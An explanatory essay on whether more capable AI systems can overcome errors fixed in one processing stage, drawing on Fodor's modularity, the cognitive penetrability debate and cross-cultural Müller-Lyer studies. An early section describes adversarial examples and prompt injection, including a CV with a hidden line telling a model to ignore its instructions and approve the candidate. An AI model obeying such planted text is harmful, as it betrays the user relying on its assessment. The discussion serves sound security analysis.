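# Can greater capability remove encapsulated vulnerabilities in AI systems?

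## What would make a vulnerability unreachable by reasoning?

The Müller-Lyer illusion is a drawing of two horizontal lines of the same length. One line ends in arrowheads that point in towards it, the other in arrowheads that point away, and to most people the line with the inward-pointing heads looks longer. A person can measure both lines with a ruler, become quite sure that they match, and still see them as unequal. An encapsulated vulnerability in an AI system would be a similar error, one that arises in one stage of the system's processing and that the rest of the system cannot correct, however much information it has. Such an error might persist even as the system becomes more capable.

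The idea of encapsulation comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued in 1983 that perception and language work through partly closed-off systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains that a system is informationally encapsulated to the extent that it cannot draw on information stored elsewhere while it processes an input. It can use only the input and its own store of information. A ruler measurement is stored elsewhere in the mind, so the visual system works without it. Cognitive impenetrability, a term from Zenon Pylyshyn, is the related thesis that a person's beliefs, goals and knowledge do not affect some perceptual processing. A system can be cognitively impenetrable without being fully encapsulated. For example, hearing speech might draw on the sight of the speaker's lips but ignore everything the listener believes. Philosophers and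 psychologists still dispute how much of human vision is closed in either sense. For machines, a practical definition of an encapsulated stage is a processing stage whose output does not change when the rest of the system holds or infers relevant information.

Someone new to the figure has a false appearance and a false belief, and measuring corrects only the belief. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the same distinction with a grey banana. Knowing that bananas are yellow changes perception if it makes the grey one look yellow, but not if the banana still looks grey and the person merely judges it to be yellow. In a machine, the counterpart of the appearance is the output of the stage, which a researcher can record, and the counterpart of the belief is what the whole system states or acts on. The distinction can therefore be applied without settling whether anything "appears"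 to the machine.

A processing stage can be unaffected by beliefs and still change slowly over time. Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion varies with age and culture, which suggests that years of visual experience, at least in childhood, help determine the illusion's strength. Philosophers call this slow change diachronic, and contrast it with synchronic change, which comes from what the system knows at that moment. The distinction is usually sharp in neural networks, because training changes their weights (the numbers that determine how they process an input) and answering a question does not.

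### Two candidate failures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. For example, the right changes to the pixel colours in a photograph of a cat, each too small to notice, may lead an image classifier to label it a toaster, though a person still sees a cat. The effect resembles an illusion, except that only the model makes the mistake.

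Prompt injection is text in untrusted content, such as a web page or an email, that a model obeys as if its user had written it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve them for interview. The model may follow that line instead of assessing it as part of the CV. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* stresses that the planted text comes from a third party, neither the user nor the AI. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says generative models are vulnerable to this because they "combine the data and instruction channels".

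Researchers mostly report the results of such attacks as an attack success rate, which means little unless the reader knows what it counts. If an attacker tries ten hiring systems ten times each and gets through once on each, the attack succeeds in 10% of attempts but on 100% of systems.

The attacker's knowledge also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights; NIST's definition adds knowledge of the training data and the architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and can typically only send queries and read the replies. White-box attacks assume a lot of access, and testers use them to measure how a system performs in the worst case. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the specific defence being tested. A defence may stop older attacks only because they weren't designed to beat it, so results against adaptive attacks are stronger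 evidence.

### Where information flows one way

A vision-language model gives text answers to questions about images. In the common design, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), which a language model takes as input. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how one such model, Qwen 2.5 VL, uses a small network to convert the encoder's output before placing the resulting vectors alongside the word vectors in the language model's input. *AdaLoop* (Han, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most vision-language models encode an image only once and without regard to the question.

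Suppose a model must answer a question q about an image x. Its encoder computes v = E(x), and its language model works out the answer from v, q and r, the reasoning it has produced so far. The encoder doesn't take q or r as input, so the model's reasoning can't change v. If an altered cat picture produces exactly the same v as a picture of a toaster, no language model can tell from v which picture it was given, however large it is or however long it reasons. This is an extreme case, and a real attack may leave traces of the cat in v that a better language model could find. The question may also contain other evidence, such as a caption.

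Words cannot change what the image encoder does, but they can change how the language model represents the image afterward. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, placed a question before the image and trained simple classifiers to tell, from the image's vectors inside the language model, which objects the question was about. Accuracy started near chance in the early layers and peaked in the middle and late ones. With control text that posed no question, it stayed at chance throughout. Adding or subtracting the pattern they had found flipped the model's answers in about 60% of cases for counting and nearly always for the other two tasks.

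An image encoder can be designed to use text. In AdaLoop, built by Han and colleagues, the question adjusts the encoder's processing, and the image passes through some of the encoder's layers several times. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) also feeds the question to the encoder. Most of the benefit disappears when a meaningless string of the same length replaces the question, so extra computation does not explain most of it. But receiving the question does not give the encoder access to the model's reasoning. In the version of AdaLoop where the language model drafts an answer after each pass, the drafts go only to the language model, and the encoder continues to work from the original question.

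Some recent models have no separate vision encoder. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, include the Gemma and Thinking Machines models in this group. They call the first layer in which visual and textual information can meet the "fusion boundary". Models without an encoder have no purely visual network before that boundary. In the encoder-free models that Brown and colleagues trained, however, the image comes before the text about it. The pieces of the image attend to one another and the text attends to the image, but later words still do not change the image's vectors.

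This second restriction comes from the causal transformer, the standard architecture of language models. It splits text into tokens, each roughly the length of a short word, and computes a vector for every token at every layer. Between layers, attention updates each token's vector with a weighted mix of information from other tokens. "Causal" means that a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so if h(i, l) is the vector of token i at layer l, h(i, l+1) depends only on h(1, l) through h(i, l). If a model processes a web page as tokens 1 to 2,000 and infers around token 2,500 that the page contains a planted command, the vectors of the first 2,000 tokens do not change.

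It can, however, copy the words out and read them again. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) explains that every token in a second copy of a text can draw on the whole first copy, while the first copy gains nothing from the second. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven models each prompt twice, and accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 comparisons and fell significantly in none. A small Gemini model's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21% to 97%. Most of the advantage vanished when the researchers asked the models to reason step by step. They suggest this is because reasoning often begins by repeating parts of the request anyway. In *PARTREP*, Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated only the least predictable tokens, about 15% of the total, and kept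 most of the gain. The average score was 68.3%, compared with 68.5% for full repetition and 66.9% for none.

Later reasoning therefore can't change the old vectors, but it can re-read the words. This makes the barrier much weaker for text than for a vision encoder, because a language model describing an image has only the encoder's vectors to work from. (Cropping the picture and encoding the crop gives the encoder new input, but the encoder is still the same.) But re-reading text adds a new representation without erasing the old one, and the same weights produce both. If the model tends to follow a command in a web page, it may follow it again when it reads the copy.

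### What could grow, and what could go away

"Capability" means general competence, but it covers several things that affect a faulty stage differently. One is model size and pretraining, the long initial training on large amounts of data. A bigger model does not necessarily have a bigger or better version of the faulty stage. For example, LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, comes in versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, but both use the same vision encoder, and all the extra parameters are in the language model.

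Inference-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to produce one answer, mostly by writing out reasoning steps. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it can help only by making better use of the stages' outputs or by giving them new inputs.

Targeted training also builds skill, and it can change the faulty stage, but it often trains a neighboring part instead. Han and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on visual puzzles such as counting, mazes and path-tracing, where it began at 12.0% accuracy. Training the language model and the connecting network, with the encoder untouched, raised accuracy to 49.9%. Letting the question adjust the encoder's own computation raised it to 60.0%, and repeated passes raised it to 64.6%. These are hard puzzles, not attacks, but the results show that training around a stage can improve accuracy substantially and that changing the stage itself may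 improve it further.

"Remove" could mean repair or compensation. A repair stops the stage from producing the false output. With compensation, the stage still produces it, but the system behaves correctly because another part checks or bypasses that output, as the person with the ruler does. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, produced compensation in a machine by damaging its encoder. They took images of animals and people with labelled parts, such as a cat's ear, and stopped the encoder from relating the image patch showing the part to the rest of the picture. They then checked how easily the part's name could be read from the language model's internal vectors. The parts became much harder to identify when the same block was applied to both the encoder and the language model. When only the encoder was blocked, its output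 was just as poor, but identification recovered most of the way because the language model supplied the missing context.

Nobody could tell from the final answer alone whether a system had repaired the vulnerability or was compensating for it. The difference shows when the compensating part is missing or busy, such as when the system has to answer at once or another program uses the encoder's output directly. It also affects what an attacker has to do, since a system that compensates still contains the stage that the attack fools.

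### A working test

Three questions help to sort an encapsulated failure from an ordinary mistake.

1. Does the error persist when the system can state the truth?
2. Does it persist as reasoning grows?
3. Does it yield when someone retrains the stage itself?

If telling the system the truth corrects a stage's output, that stage was not encapsulated. If the stage's output stays wrong and only the final answer improves, the system is compensating, and examining both outputs can reveal this where the design allows it. More reasoning needs a separate test, because a model might fail to use a fact at first but manage it after some work. An error that survives both tests may still give way to retraining. The stage is then closed synchronically (knowledge can't correct it in the moment) but open diachronically (training can change it over time), as the human visual system may be. Retraining locates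 the fault in the stage only if the rest of the system stays fixed. Otherwise, the improvement could come from the language model learning to discount the encoder's output.

*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) illustrates these questions and how easily their answers can mislead. It tested two of Anthropic's models on newly drawn illusions. Claude Sonnet 5.5, with reasoning switched on, gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time when asked for the physical fact, such as which line is actually longer. When it was told that the lines were equal and asked which still looked longer, 85% of the answers that named a side matched the illusion. Reasoning made little difference, with 87% in the calls where the model did reason and 85% in those where it did not. This looks like persistence on the first two counts. But Watanabe points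 out that the model may have learnt how people describe such figures, in which case it was answering a question about appearances sensibly and no stage was being fooled. The experiment did not test retraining, and the recorded answers cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

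## Is human perception closed to what a person knows?

In 1947 the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Cecile Goodman reported that children saw coins as larger than cardboard discs of the same size, and that poor children saw the coins as larger than wealthy children did. About 300 similar experiments followed within a decade, according to Pylyshyn's *Is Vision Continuous with Cognition?* (1999). Psychologists in this movement, known as the New Look, held that a person's needs, expectations and beliefs shape what they see from the start. They considered perception a kind of problem-solving, with no sharp boundary between it and thought.

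Firestone and Scholl, in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), note that later researchers could repeat effects like the coin result only when people judged from memory, not while they were looking. A child may remember a coin as large, or call it large, even if it never looked large. Much of the later dispute about cognitive impenetrability concerns whether experiments can distinguish what people see from what they remember or say.

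### Fodor's modules

Fodor agreed with the New Look that seeing involves inference, in the sense that the light reaching the eye fits many possible scenes and the visual system must supply information of its own to settle on one. But Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, denied that the system can therefore use everything the person knows. He compared perception to blinking. If a friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink, even if you are certain that this friend would never hurt you. Fodor argued that perception involves far more inference than a blink does but is closed to what a person knows in much the same way.

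In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) used the word "modules" for mental systems that are closed to the rest of what a person knows. He compared a module to a special-purpose computer with its own database. He treated modularity as a matter of degree, and called a system modular if it was so "to some interesting extent". McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion*, count nine features in his account. Modules are encapsulated, fast and automatic, handle one kind of input and give simple outputs. Other parts of the mind have little access to their intermediate steps. They also have fixed brain circuits, characteristic ways of breaking down and a characteristic course of development. Fodor expected to find modules only in the five senses and in language. He thought reasoning could not be modular, because almost any belief may turn out to bear on whether another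 is true.

Fodor cited persistent illusions more often than any other evidence. The Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to people who want them to look equal, have measured them, or understand the cause of the illusion. On the textbook explanation, the line with inward-pointing heads resembles the far corner of a room, and the other line resembles the near edge of a building. An object's size is roughly its visual angle multiplied by its distance. The two lines have the same visual angle, so if the visual system treats the line that resembles a far corner as more distant, it also treats that line as longer. Edward (2011) doubts this explanation in *Theory-Laden Experience and Illusions*, because neither line actually looks further away. But Fodor's argument required only that the illusion persist, which it does whatever its cause.

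Perception might have access to none of a person's background information, some of it, or all of it. It can't be none, because perceptual inference needs premises. But illusions persist even when people know they are illusions, which is evidence against access to all of it. Fodor's modest conclusion was that, of what people know, "at most, less than all of it" affects how they see.

Fodor cared whether beliefs can alter perception because the answer affects how science settles disagreements. In *Observation Reconsidered* (1984), he argued that people with the same senses will mostly observe the same things, however much their theories differ. Scientists who disagree can then settle some disputes by observation. If beliefs shaped perception at every stage, each side might see its own theory confirmed.

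### Before and after early vision

Pylyshyn argued that a person's beliefs, goals and expectations cannot affect what early vision computes. Early vision is his name for the stage that turns signals from the eyes into a description of the surfaces in view, including their three-dimensional shapes. In his view, beliefs, goals and expectations can still affect seeing before this stage, by directing attention to a place or a property, and after it, by helping the person recognise the object by comparing the description with memory.

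Someone looking for their keys on a messy desk, for example, attends to small shiny things. Early vision then produces a small, jagged shape, which the person recognises from memory as the keys. Knowledge helped them decide where to look and identify the shape, but early vision alone produced the shape. The same account can explain a famous New Look result, that people need a longer exposure to recognise a playing card in the wrong colour, such as a black ace of hearts. They may see its shape and colour as quickly as any other card's but take longer to recognise it.

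Pylyshyn also had a strict definition of penetration. A system is cognitively penetrable if its output changes with the person's beliefs or goals in a way that makes sense given what those beliefs and goals are about. Solving a crossword qualifies, because someone who is told that the answer is a river starts thinking of rivers. Newen and Vetter (2017), in *Why cognitive penetration of our perceptual experience is still the most plausible account*, discuss a case that doesn't qualify, in which thinking about an exam brings on a migraine and the migraine causes flashes of light. The thought changes what the person sees, but only by accident. Newen and Vetter exclude this case too, although their definition is looser than Pylyshyn's. It requires only a systematic causal link between the content of a belief and the experience, even if the link isn't logical.

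Early vision can do sophisticated work without using beliefs. When one part of a picture changes how another part looks, information is moving within vision. Pylyshyn found that nearly all the "top-down" effects in the literature were of this kind. He also thought early vision has built-in assumptions about light and geometry, which would explain why it seems so intelligent.

His thesis allows that knowledge may affect how things finally look. Newen and Vetter read him as letting interpretation enter after early vision but before the experience is complete. They therefore call his claim weak impenetrability and contrast it with the strong claim, defended by Firestone and Scholl, that nothing a person believes can affect any of the processing that produces visual experience.

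### Churchland and the effects of training

The philosopher Paul Churchland thought that Fodor's view of perception was wrong and wouldn't help science even if it were right. In *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality* (1988), Churchland pointed out that people with the same built-in assumptions may all agree and all be mistaken, which he called "a universal dogmatism". Fodor answered in *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"* (1988) that the built-in assumptions concern things like the geometry of solid objects and their flat images, and that few scientific disputes depend on these. People might even use observation and inference to discover their own perceptual biases and correct for them.

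Churchland's evidence that perception is open began with ambiguous figures. People can learn to make a drawing of a cube flip between two orientations, or a drawing of a duck look like a rabbit, and he thought they did it by changing their assumptions. His most striking example is a card of a single colour, folded and stood half open so that one inside face is in slight shadow. Both faces appear to have the same colour. If the viewer closes one eye and imagines that the fold is nearer than the edges, the card seems to turn inside out and its faces appear to have different colours, because a shadow no longer explains the difference in brightness.

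Fodor replied that believing the figure is a duck does not make the duck appear. People flip the figure by looking at a different point, or just by waiting. He compared this to someone who claims to control their heart rate at will but does it by touching their toes a hundred times. With the card, people can use such tricks to change the shape they see, and the colour they see then changes automatically. This reply is plausible, but it relies heavily on attention, which Fodor himself called "a wild card".

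Churchland's stronger argument was that learning shapes perception. If the Müller-Lyer illusion comes from years of practice at judging size and distance, then someone with a different kind of practice shouldn't see it. He also described experiments in which people wore lenses that inverted their view. Knowing what the lenses did didn't help at first. After about a week of moving around and handling things, though, the wearers reportedly stopped seeing the world as upside down, and were briefly disoriented again after taking the lenses off.

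Fodor thought there was a more ordinary explanation. The lens wearers may have learnt to reach down for what looked up. One would expect the link between what people see and how they reach to be adjustable, because children must keep recalibrating it as their bodies grow. Fodor also cited research by Held and Bossom in which people adapted much less if someone wheeled them around than if they moved and acted for themselves. To refute modularity, he argued, Churchland needed a case with no such explanation, such as a person whose visual experience changes because they have learnt physics.

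In the same reply, Fodor distinguished synchronic encapsulation, in which perception is closed to what a person knows at the time, from diachronic encapsulation, in which it is closed even to long training. He thought there was a respectable case for the synchronic kind, but he called the diachronic kind "moot" because nobody had the evidence.

McCauley and Henrich count the Müller-Lyer illusion as penetrated if it disappears or measurably shrinks because someone has learnt a theory or gained wider visual experience. They call penetration synchronic if the change happens within a few seconds and diachronic if it takes weeks or more, with a continuum between the two. They knew of no evidence that anyone had penetrated this illusion synchronically. They argue that diachronic penetration does happen, because people from different cultures differ in how strongly they see the illusion. That would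 be a serious problem for Fodor's view that modules are largely innate and that experience triggers them without shaping them.

A change in perception through training would not necessarily show that *knowledge* changes perception. *Two Types of Theories* (1995) distinguishes changing a person's high-level theories directly from changing low-level ones through training, and argues that Churchland's claims lose their significance for the theory of knowledge because he doesn't distinguish the two. An experiment by Peterson and Gibson, which Firestone and Scholl discuss, suggests that the distinction is real. When either side of a border could be the figure, people tend to see the side with a familiar outline, such as a woman's profile, as the figure. This preference disappears when the picture is upside down, even if people know what the shape is. Years of seeing upright people have apparently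 made viewers' vision more sensitive to certain contours, but knowing what the upside-down shape is does not have this effect.

### Firestone and Scholl's six pitfalls

By 2016 many psychologists had returned to a view like the New Look. Firestone and Scholl counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that reported effects of thoughts, feelings or intentions on perception. According to these papers, wearing a heavy backpack makes hills look steeper, desirable objects look closer than undesirable ones, and thinking about one's unethical actions makes the world look darker. Firestone and Scholl argued that none of these papers provided good evidence of such effects.

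They first set aside effects that nobody disputes. Closing your eyes changes what you see, but only by changing the input. A beep can make two moving discs seem to bounce off each other when they would otherwise seem to pass, but this happens whatever the person thinks. They argued that the remaining effects all have at least one of six problems.

1. Researchers look for an effect where their theory predicts it, and don't check that it disappears where the theory says it should.
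2. They mistake a change in judgement for a change in perception.
3. Participants guess what the study is about and answer accordingly.
4. The images differ in simple features such as brightness, which explain the result without any help from beliefs.
5. A belief changes where people direct their attention, and so changes the input to vision much as moving the eyes would.
6. The effect is on memory or recognition, which come after seeing.

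The backpack study is an example of the third problem. When Frank Durgin and colleagues gave people a plausible reason for wearing the backpack, that it held equipment for monitoring their muscles, it no longer affected their estimates of the slope. A study that found people detect moral words more easily than other words is an example of the sixth problem. Firestone and Scholl found a similar advantage for words about fashion. Related words in a list make one another easier to recognise, so morality wasn't needed to explain the result.

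Their check for the first problem comes from a mistake in art history. Some people once suggested that El Greco painted elongated figures because an eye defect made him see the world as stretched. But he would have seen his canvas as stretched too, so the two distortions would have cancelled out.

Firestone and Scholl applied this reasoning to the study of unethical actions. In the original, people recalled an ethical or unethical action and then rated the brightness of the room with a number. Firestone and Scholl had them choose a matching grey patch. Suppose that guilt makes a surface of brightness *r* look like *f*(*r*). People choose the patch of brightness *p* that looks the same as the room, so *f*(*p*) = *f*(*r*). As long as *f* doesn't make different brightnesses look alike, *p* = *r*, and guilt should have no effect on the choice. But people who had recalled an unethical action still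 chose darker patches. The effect appeared where a real change in perception would have cancelled itself out, so it must have had some other cause. (One could reply that guilt darkens rooms and leaves grey patches alone, but that is a stranger claim than the original one.)

A study of doorways failed the same check. People holding a wide rod across their bodies had judged the gap between two poles to be narrower, indicating its width by having the experimenter adjust a measuring tape. Firestone and Scholl replaced the tape with a second gap that people could also walk through. If the rod made gaps look narrower, it should have affected both gaps equally and the effect should have disappeared, but it didn't. Later experiments traced the effect to the demands of the task.

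These experiments seriously undermine the studies they target. The case against the other papers is weaker because it shows only that they might have fallen into a pitfall. Firestone and Scholl put the burden of proof on anyone who reports a top-down effect. Newen and Vetter put it on those who claim that vision is sealed off from what a person knows, because that claim covers every visual experience.

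In one of the 34 commentaries the journal published, Christoph Witzel, Maria Olkkonen and Karl Gegenfurtner defended the grey banana experiments, which may be the hardest case for Firestone and Scholl. People adjusted the colour of a picture of a banana until it looked grey. They went slightly too far, towards blue, as one would expect if a truly grey banana looked a little yellow to them. Witzel and colleagues argued that none of the six pitfalls applied. Even so, the effect might come from a link between that shape and yellow that the visual system itself stored after seeing thousands of bananas. A better test of penetration would be to tell people something new about an object's usual colour and see whether the object then looks different.

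Another commentator, Gary Lupyan, objected to dismissing effects as "just" attention or "just" memory. If a belief makes someone attend to red things, and those things then look different, the belief may be changing perception through attention. Firestone and Scholl held to their conclusion in their reply. Vetter, Badde and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating cognitive penetrability of perception across the senses* that researchers usually don't count shifts of attention from one place to another as a cognitive influence, but typically have counted attention to a feature or an object. Much of this disagreement is about where perception stops, and more experiments of the same kind won't settle that question.

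### Prediction and the brain

Predictive processing is the theory that the brain constantly predicts the signals from its senses and uses the errors to revise its predictions. Higher levels of processing send predictions down to lower ones, so one would expect beliefs to influence perception all the time. The philosopher Andy Clark, a leading supporter, wrote in 2013 that the lines between perception and cognition become "fuzzy, perhaps even vanishing".

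Persistent illusions are awkward for this view. Suppose that, from vision alone, one Müller-Lyer line seems 10% longer, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and that a ruler gives a difference of 0% with a standard error of 0.5. The best estimate weights each figure by the inverse of its squared error:

(10/25 + 0/0.25) ÷ (1/25 + 1/0.25) ≈ 0.1%

A visual system that combined all the available evidence in this way would make the lines look equal. Supporters of predictive processing can reply that the belief that the lines are equal, which comes from measuring them with a ruler, gets very little weight at the levels that estimate length. That may be true, but a belief that never gets much weight there is hard to distinguish from one that vision cannot use.

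Ryan Ogilvie and Peter Carruthers took a less sweeping position in *Opening Up Vision* (2016). They found the main arguments for encapsulation unpersuasive and cited neuroscientific evidence that goals and expectations influence even early vision. They concluded that encapsulation isn't a defining feature of visual processing, but thought mainstream vision science could easily accommodate this.

The anatomical argument against encapsulation is that brain areas are heavily connected. Newen and Vetter report that each cortical area connects to 66% of the others, and many of these connections run back from higher areas to the visual cortex. But Firestone and Scholl point out that the visual cortex also takes part in imagery, recall and the processing of rewards, so a signal that arrives there may have nothing to do with seeing. The connections show that beliefs could reach vision, but finding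 out whether beliefs change it requires studying what the signals do.

Timing might help, since some defenders of impenetrability limit the sealed module to roughly the first 100 milliseconds after an image appears. Newen and Vetter object that defenders make this module smaller and earlier whenever measurement improves. They also think Firestone and Scholl's module is implausibly large, because it includes everything up to conscious experience and so may well include some cognition.

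Vetter and colleagues reviewed the evidence for all the senses. They define penetration as a change in perceptual experience that comes from higher cognitive content, such as a memory, belief, intention or piece of abstract knowledge. They recognise that most experiments can only measure what people report, and recommend several ways around this, including measuring sensitivity separately from willingness to say yes. Researchers often calculate sensitivity as d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the rate of correct detections, *F* is the rate of false alarms, and *z* converts each rate into standard deviations. Suppose someone reports a faint shape 84% of the time when it is there and 16% of the time when it isn't, which gives a d′ of about 2. After a hint, the rates rise to 93% and 31%. They now detect the shape more often, but d′ is still about 2, so the hint has only made them readier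 to say yes.

Brain recordings offer another way to test whether what a person knows affects perception. A person's later judgement is unlikely to affect activity in the early sensory areas or the first electrical responses to an image, so Vetter and colleagues regard changes in either as good evidence of penetration. They cite findings that expectations can shift how neurons respond to the same input. This is better evidence than most of what Firestone and Scholl criticised, and it is hard to reconcile with early visual processing being completely isolated. It is less decisive about whether beliefs affect perception, because many expectations reflect regularities that people have learned but cannot state, and the review leaves open whether these count as cognitive.

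A black-and-white picture can look like random patches until people see the full photograph it came from, after which they immediately recognise what the patches show. Something stored in memory has changed what they see. But the photograph gave them a visual memory as well as a fact, so a spoken description would be a cleaner test of the effect of the fact alone. Vetter and colleagues conclude that many of the senses are penetrable by knowledge, to varying degrees, though some are not. Smell is one of the penetrable senses, since people given the same odour twice, labelled once as Parmesan and once as vomit, don't recognise that it is the same.

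Clarke (2021) argues that cognition can affect perception even if perception consists of encapsulated modules. For example, if one module handles colour and another handles shape, a belief could affect what each of them receives. The belief would then alter what the person sees, although each module would still work only from its input and its own database. This defence keeps Fodor's modules but gives up the idea that perception as a whole is closed to belief.

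### What a persistent illusion proves

The lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion look about the same whether a person believes they are equal or unequal. Vision would be closed to belief only if this held for every image and every belief, and the illusion is a single case. That case is enough to refute the idea that vision has access to everything a person knows and gives it proper weight, and Fodor originally used the illusion in much this way. But his definition of a module also required that it use only its own database and the current input, and finding one belief that has no effect on vision can't establish that vision meets this requirement.

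Fodor wrote in 1984 that, to the best of his knowledge, all the standard perceptual illusions persist when the viewer knows they are illusions. This is stronger evidence than a single illusion, but there is a selection effect, since an illusion that vanished once explained would be unlikely to become standard. Newen and Vetter add that illusions are rare in everyday seeing, and that figures like the Müller-Lyer lines are much simpler than a cluttered natural scene. Knowledge might be more useful when the image is ambiguous or incomplete, as with the black-and-white patches.

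Edward raises a doubt about even the single case. Someone who knows the Müller-Lyer figure well might see it *as* a figure with equal lines while the arrowheads still distorted how the lines look. Their knowledge would have affected their experience without removing the illusion. Edward doesn't offer a way to test this, but a simpler version is testable. If knowing the truth shrank the illusion from 20% to 18%, people would still say one line looks longer, and nobody would notice the change without measuring it. Asking whether an illusion is still there is therefore a poor way to find out whether knowledge affects it.

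If the illusion persists for a few minutes after someone measures it with a ruler, that is also weak evidence that it would persist for years. Fodor required a module's limits to be relatively permanent, which such a short test can't establish. The illusion could resist everything a person knows today and still depend on what they grew up looking at.

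## Do knowledge, expertise or practice weaken human illusions?

If growing up among straight walls and square corners produces the Müller-Lyer illusion, people who grow up without them should see it weakly or not at all. Marshall Segall and colleagues tested this in a six-year study, published in full in 1966. They showed the figure to nearly 2,000 people from 16 societies, including groups in Senegal, the Philippines, the Congo Basin and the Kalahari Desert. Each person judged which line was longer in 12 drawings, in which the true difference between the lines varied. A person's score was the number of choices that matched the illusion. Americans in Evanston, Illinois, scored high, and people in many other societies scored much lower. The San, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, seemed to barely see the illusion.

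Segall's team thought that people who live among rectangular buildings might learn to treat arrowheads as corners, which would explain the pattern. McCauley and Henrich rely on these results to argue for diachronic penetration.

### The case against culture

In *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, Amir and Firestone (2025) argue from five lines of evidence that the illusion is almost certainly not a product of culture. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes the societies most psychological research draws on.

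The first is that some animals see the illusion too. Researchers trained guppies to swim to the longer of two lines for food, then showed them Müller-Lyer lines of equal length. The guppies chose the line that looks longer to people, although they had grown up in a tank of gravel and plants. Pigeons, parakeets, horses, capuchin monkeys and bearded dragons also show the effect. One study found no illusion in British pet dogs, although they live among as many corners as their owners.

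Natural landscapes contain enough information to produce the Müller-Lyer illusion. Howe and Purves used a laser scanner to record the distance of every point in images of grass, trees and gentle slopes, then searched the images for places that matched the figure's lines and arrowheads. Where the heads pointed inward, the line was more likely to come from a physically longer object. Scenes with buildings showed the same bias, but it was no stronger there.

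The illusion also occurs with semicircles in place of arrowheads, with only dots, and with faces in profile that look towards or away from each other, so it doesn't require straight lines or sharp angles.

People can also feel the illusion. Suzuki and Arashida had blindfolded people trace raised versions of the figure with a finger. One line had to be 1.3 times as long as the other for the two to feel equal, close to the ratio of 1.28 for the visual version. In other experiments, people blind from birth felt the illusion at least as strongly as sighted people did.

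Gandhi and colleagues tested nine children in northern India, aged 8 to 16, who had been born with dense cataracts. Surgeons replaced the lens in one eye, and the children wore a patch over it for 48 hours. Soon after the patch came off, the researchers showed them several versions of the figure, and every child saw the illusion in every version.

Joseph Henrich and colleagues object that this sample was tiny, that the measure was crude, and that nobody knows how much the children had seen earlier in life. Amir and Firestone reply that nine children out of nine would answer this way by chance only once in 512 times, and that some of the blind people in the touch experiments couldn't tell light from dark. The psychologist Richard Gregory studied a man who regained his sight after about fifty years and found that he mostly did not see such illusions, but one man is weaker evidence than nine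 children who all answered the same way.

Segall's data also have serious problems. His team excluded people whose answers suggested confusion or bias, including those who picked the line favoured by the illusion every time. In some societies this removed more than half the participants. The team acknowledged that with everyone included, the Zulu scores would have been closer to the Western ones. The testers often worked through interpreters, and one admitted to an impulse to make people reconsider answers he didn't expect.

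The carpentry explanation fits the scores poorly in any case. Only the Zulu and the San lived mainly in round houses, and the Zulu were slightly above average in susceptibility. The Bété farmers of Ivory Coast had rectangular houses, doors and windows, yet they were among the three least susceptible groups, as were labourers at a South African gold mine. Other researchers found the opposite of Segall's pattern. In one South African study, rural Xhosa people saw a stronger illusion than urban Xhosa people.

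This is a strong case against the claim that Western surroundings create the illusion, but a weaker one against the claim that experience changes its strength, since an illusion could be present from birth and still grow or shrink. Howe and Purves's result is compatible with each person learning the pattern from the landscape they live in, although Amir and Firestone think an evolved origin is at least as likely. Still, Segall's data are now poor evidence that upbringing matters. Experiments that train people, or compare people with different training, are a more direct test of whether experience affects the illusion.

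### Intelligence and spatial skill

People with greater general ability might see weaker illusions than others, but the evidence is thin. *The BTPI*, which introduces an online set of illusion tests, notes that relatively few studies have looked at differences between individuals.

Most research on intelligence and vision measures how small a difference a person can detect, for example in colour or contrast. *Visual orientation discrimination skills are tightly linked* reports that scores on perceptual tasks usually correlate with IQ at 0.2 to 0.4. But detecting small differences is not the same as resisting an illusion. In the small sample of *Closely matched comparisons suggest that separable processes mediate contextual size illusions* (2025), people's ability to tell line lengths apart did not correlate with how strongly they saw the Müller-Lyer illusion.

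In the largest relevant study, *Individual differences in visual-geometric illusions* (1987), Coren and Porac gave 490 people five tests of spatial ability and 26 versions of various illusions. People with better spatial skills saw weaker illusions of length but stronger illusions of area and direction. Skill may also strengthen the Shepard tabletop illusion, in which two identical tabletops look different because they point in different directions. *What contributes to our perception of the Shepard Tabletop Illusion?* found that people who were better at mentally rotating objects saw a slightly stronger illusion, though the correlation was about 0.2 and barely significant.

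If general ability protected people from illusions, someone who resisted one illusion should tend to resist others. *A novel visual illusion paradigm provides evidence for a general factor* (Makowski, Te and colleagues, 2023) tested ten illusions and concluded that people differ in overall sensitivity. By contrast, *Is there a neural common factor for visual illusions?* (Jastrzębowska, Ozkirli and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 illusions in 30 people and found mostly weak correlations, except between closely related illusions such as two versions of the same figure.

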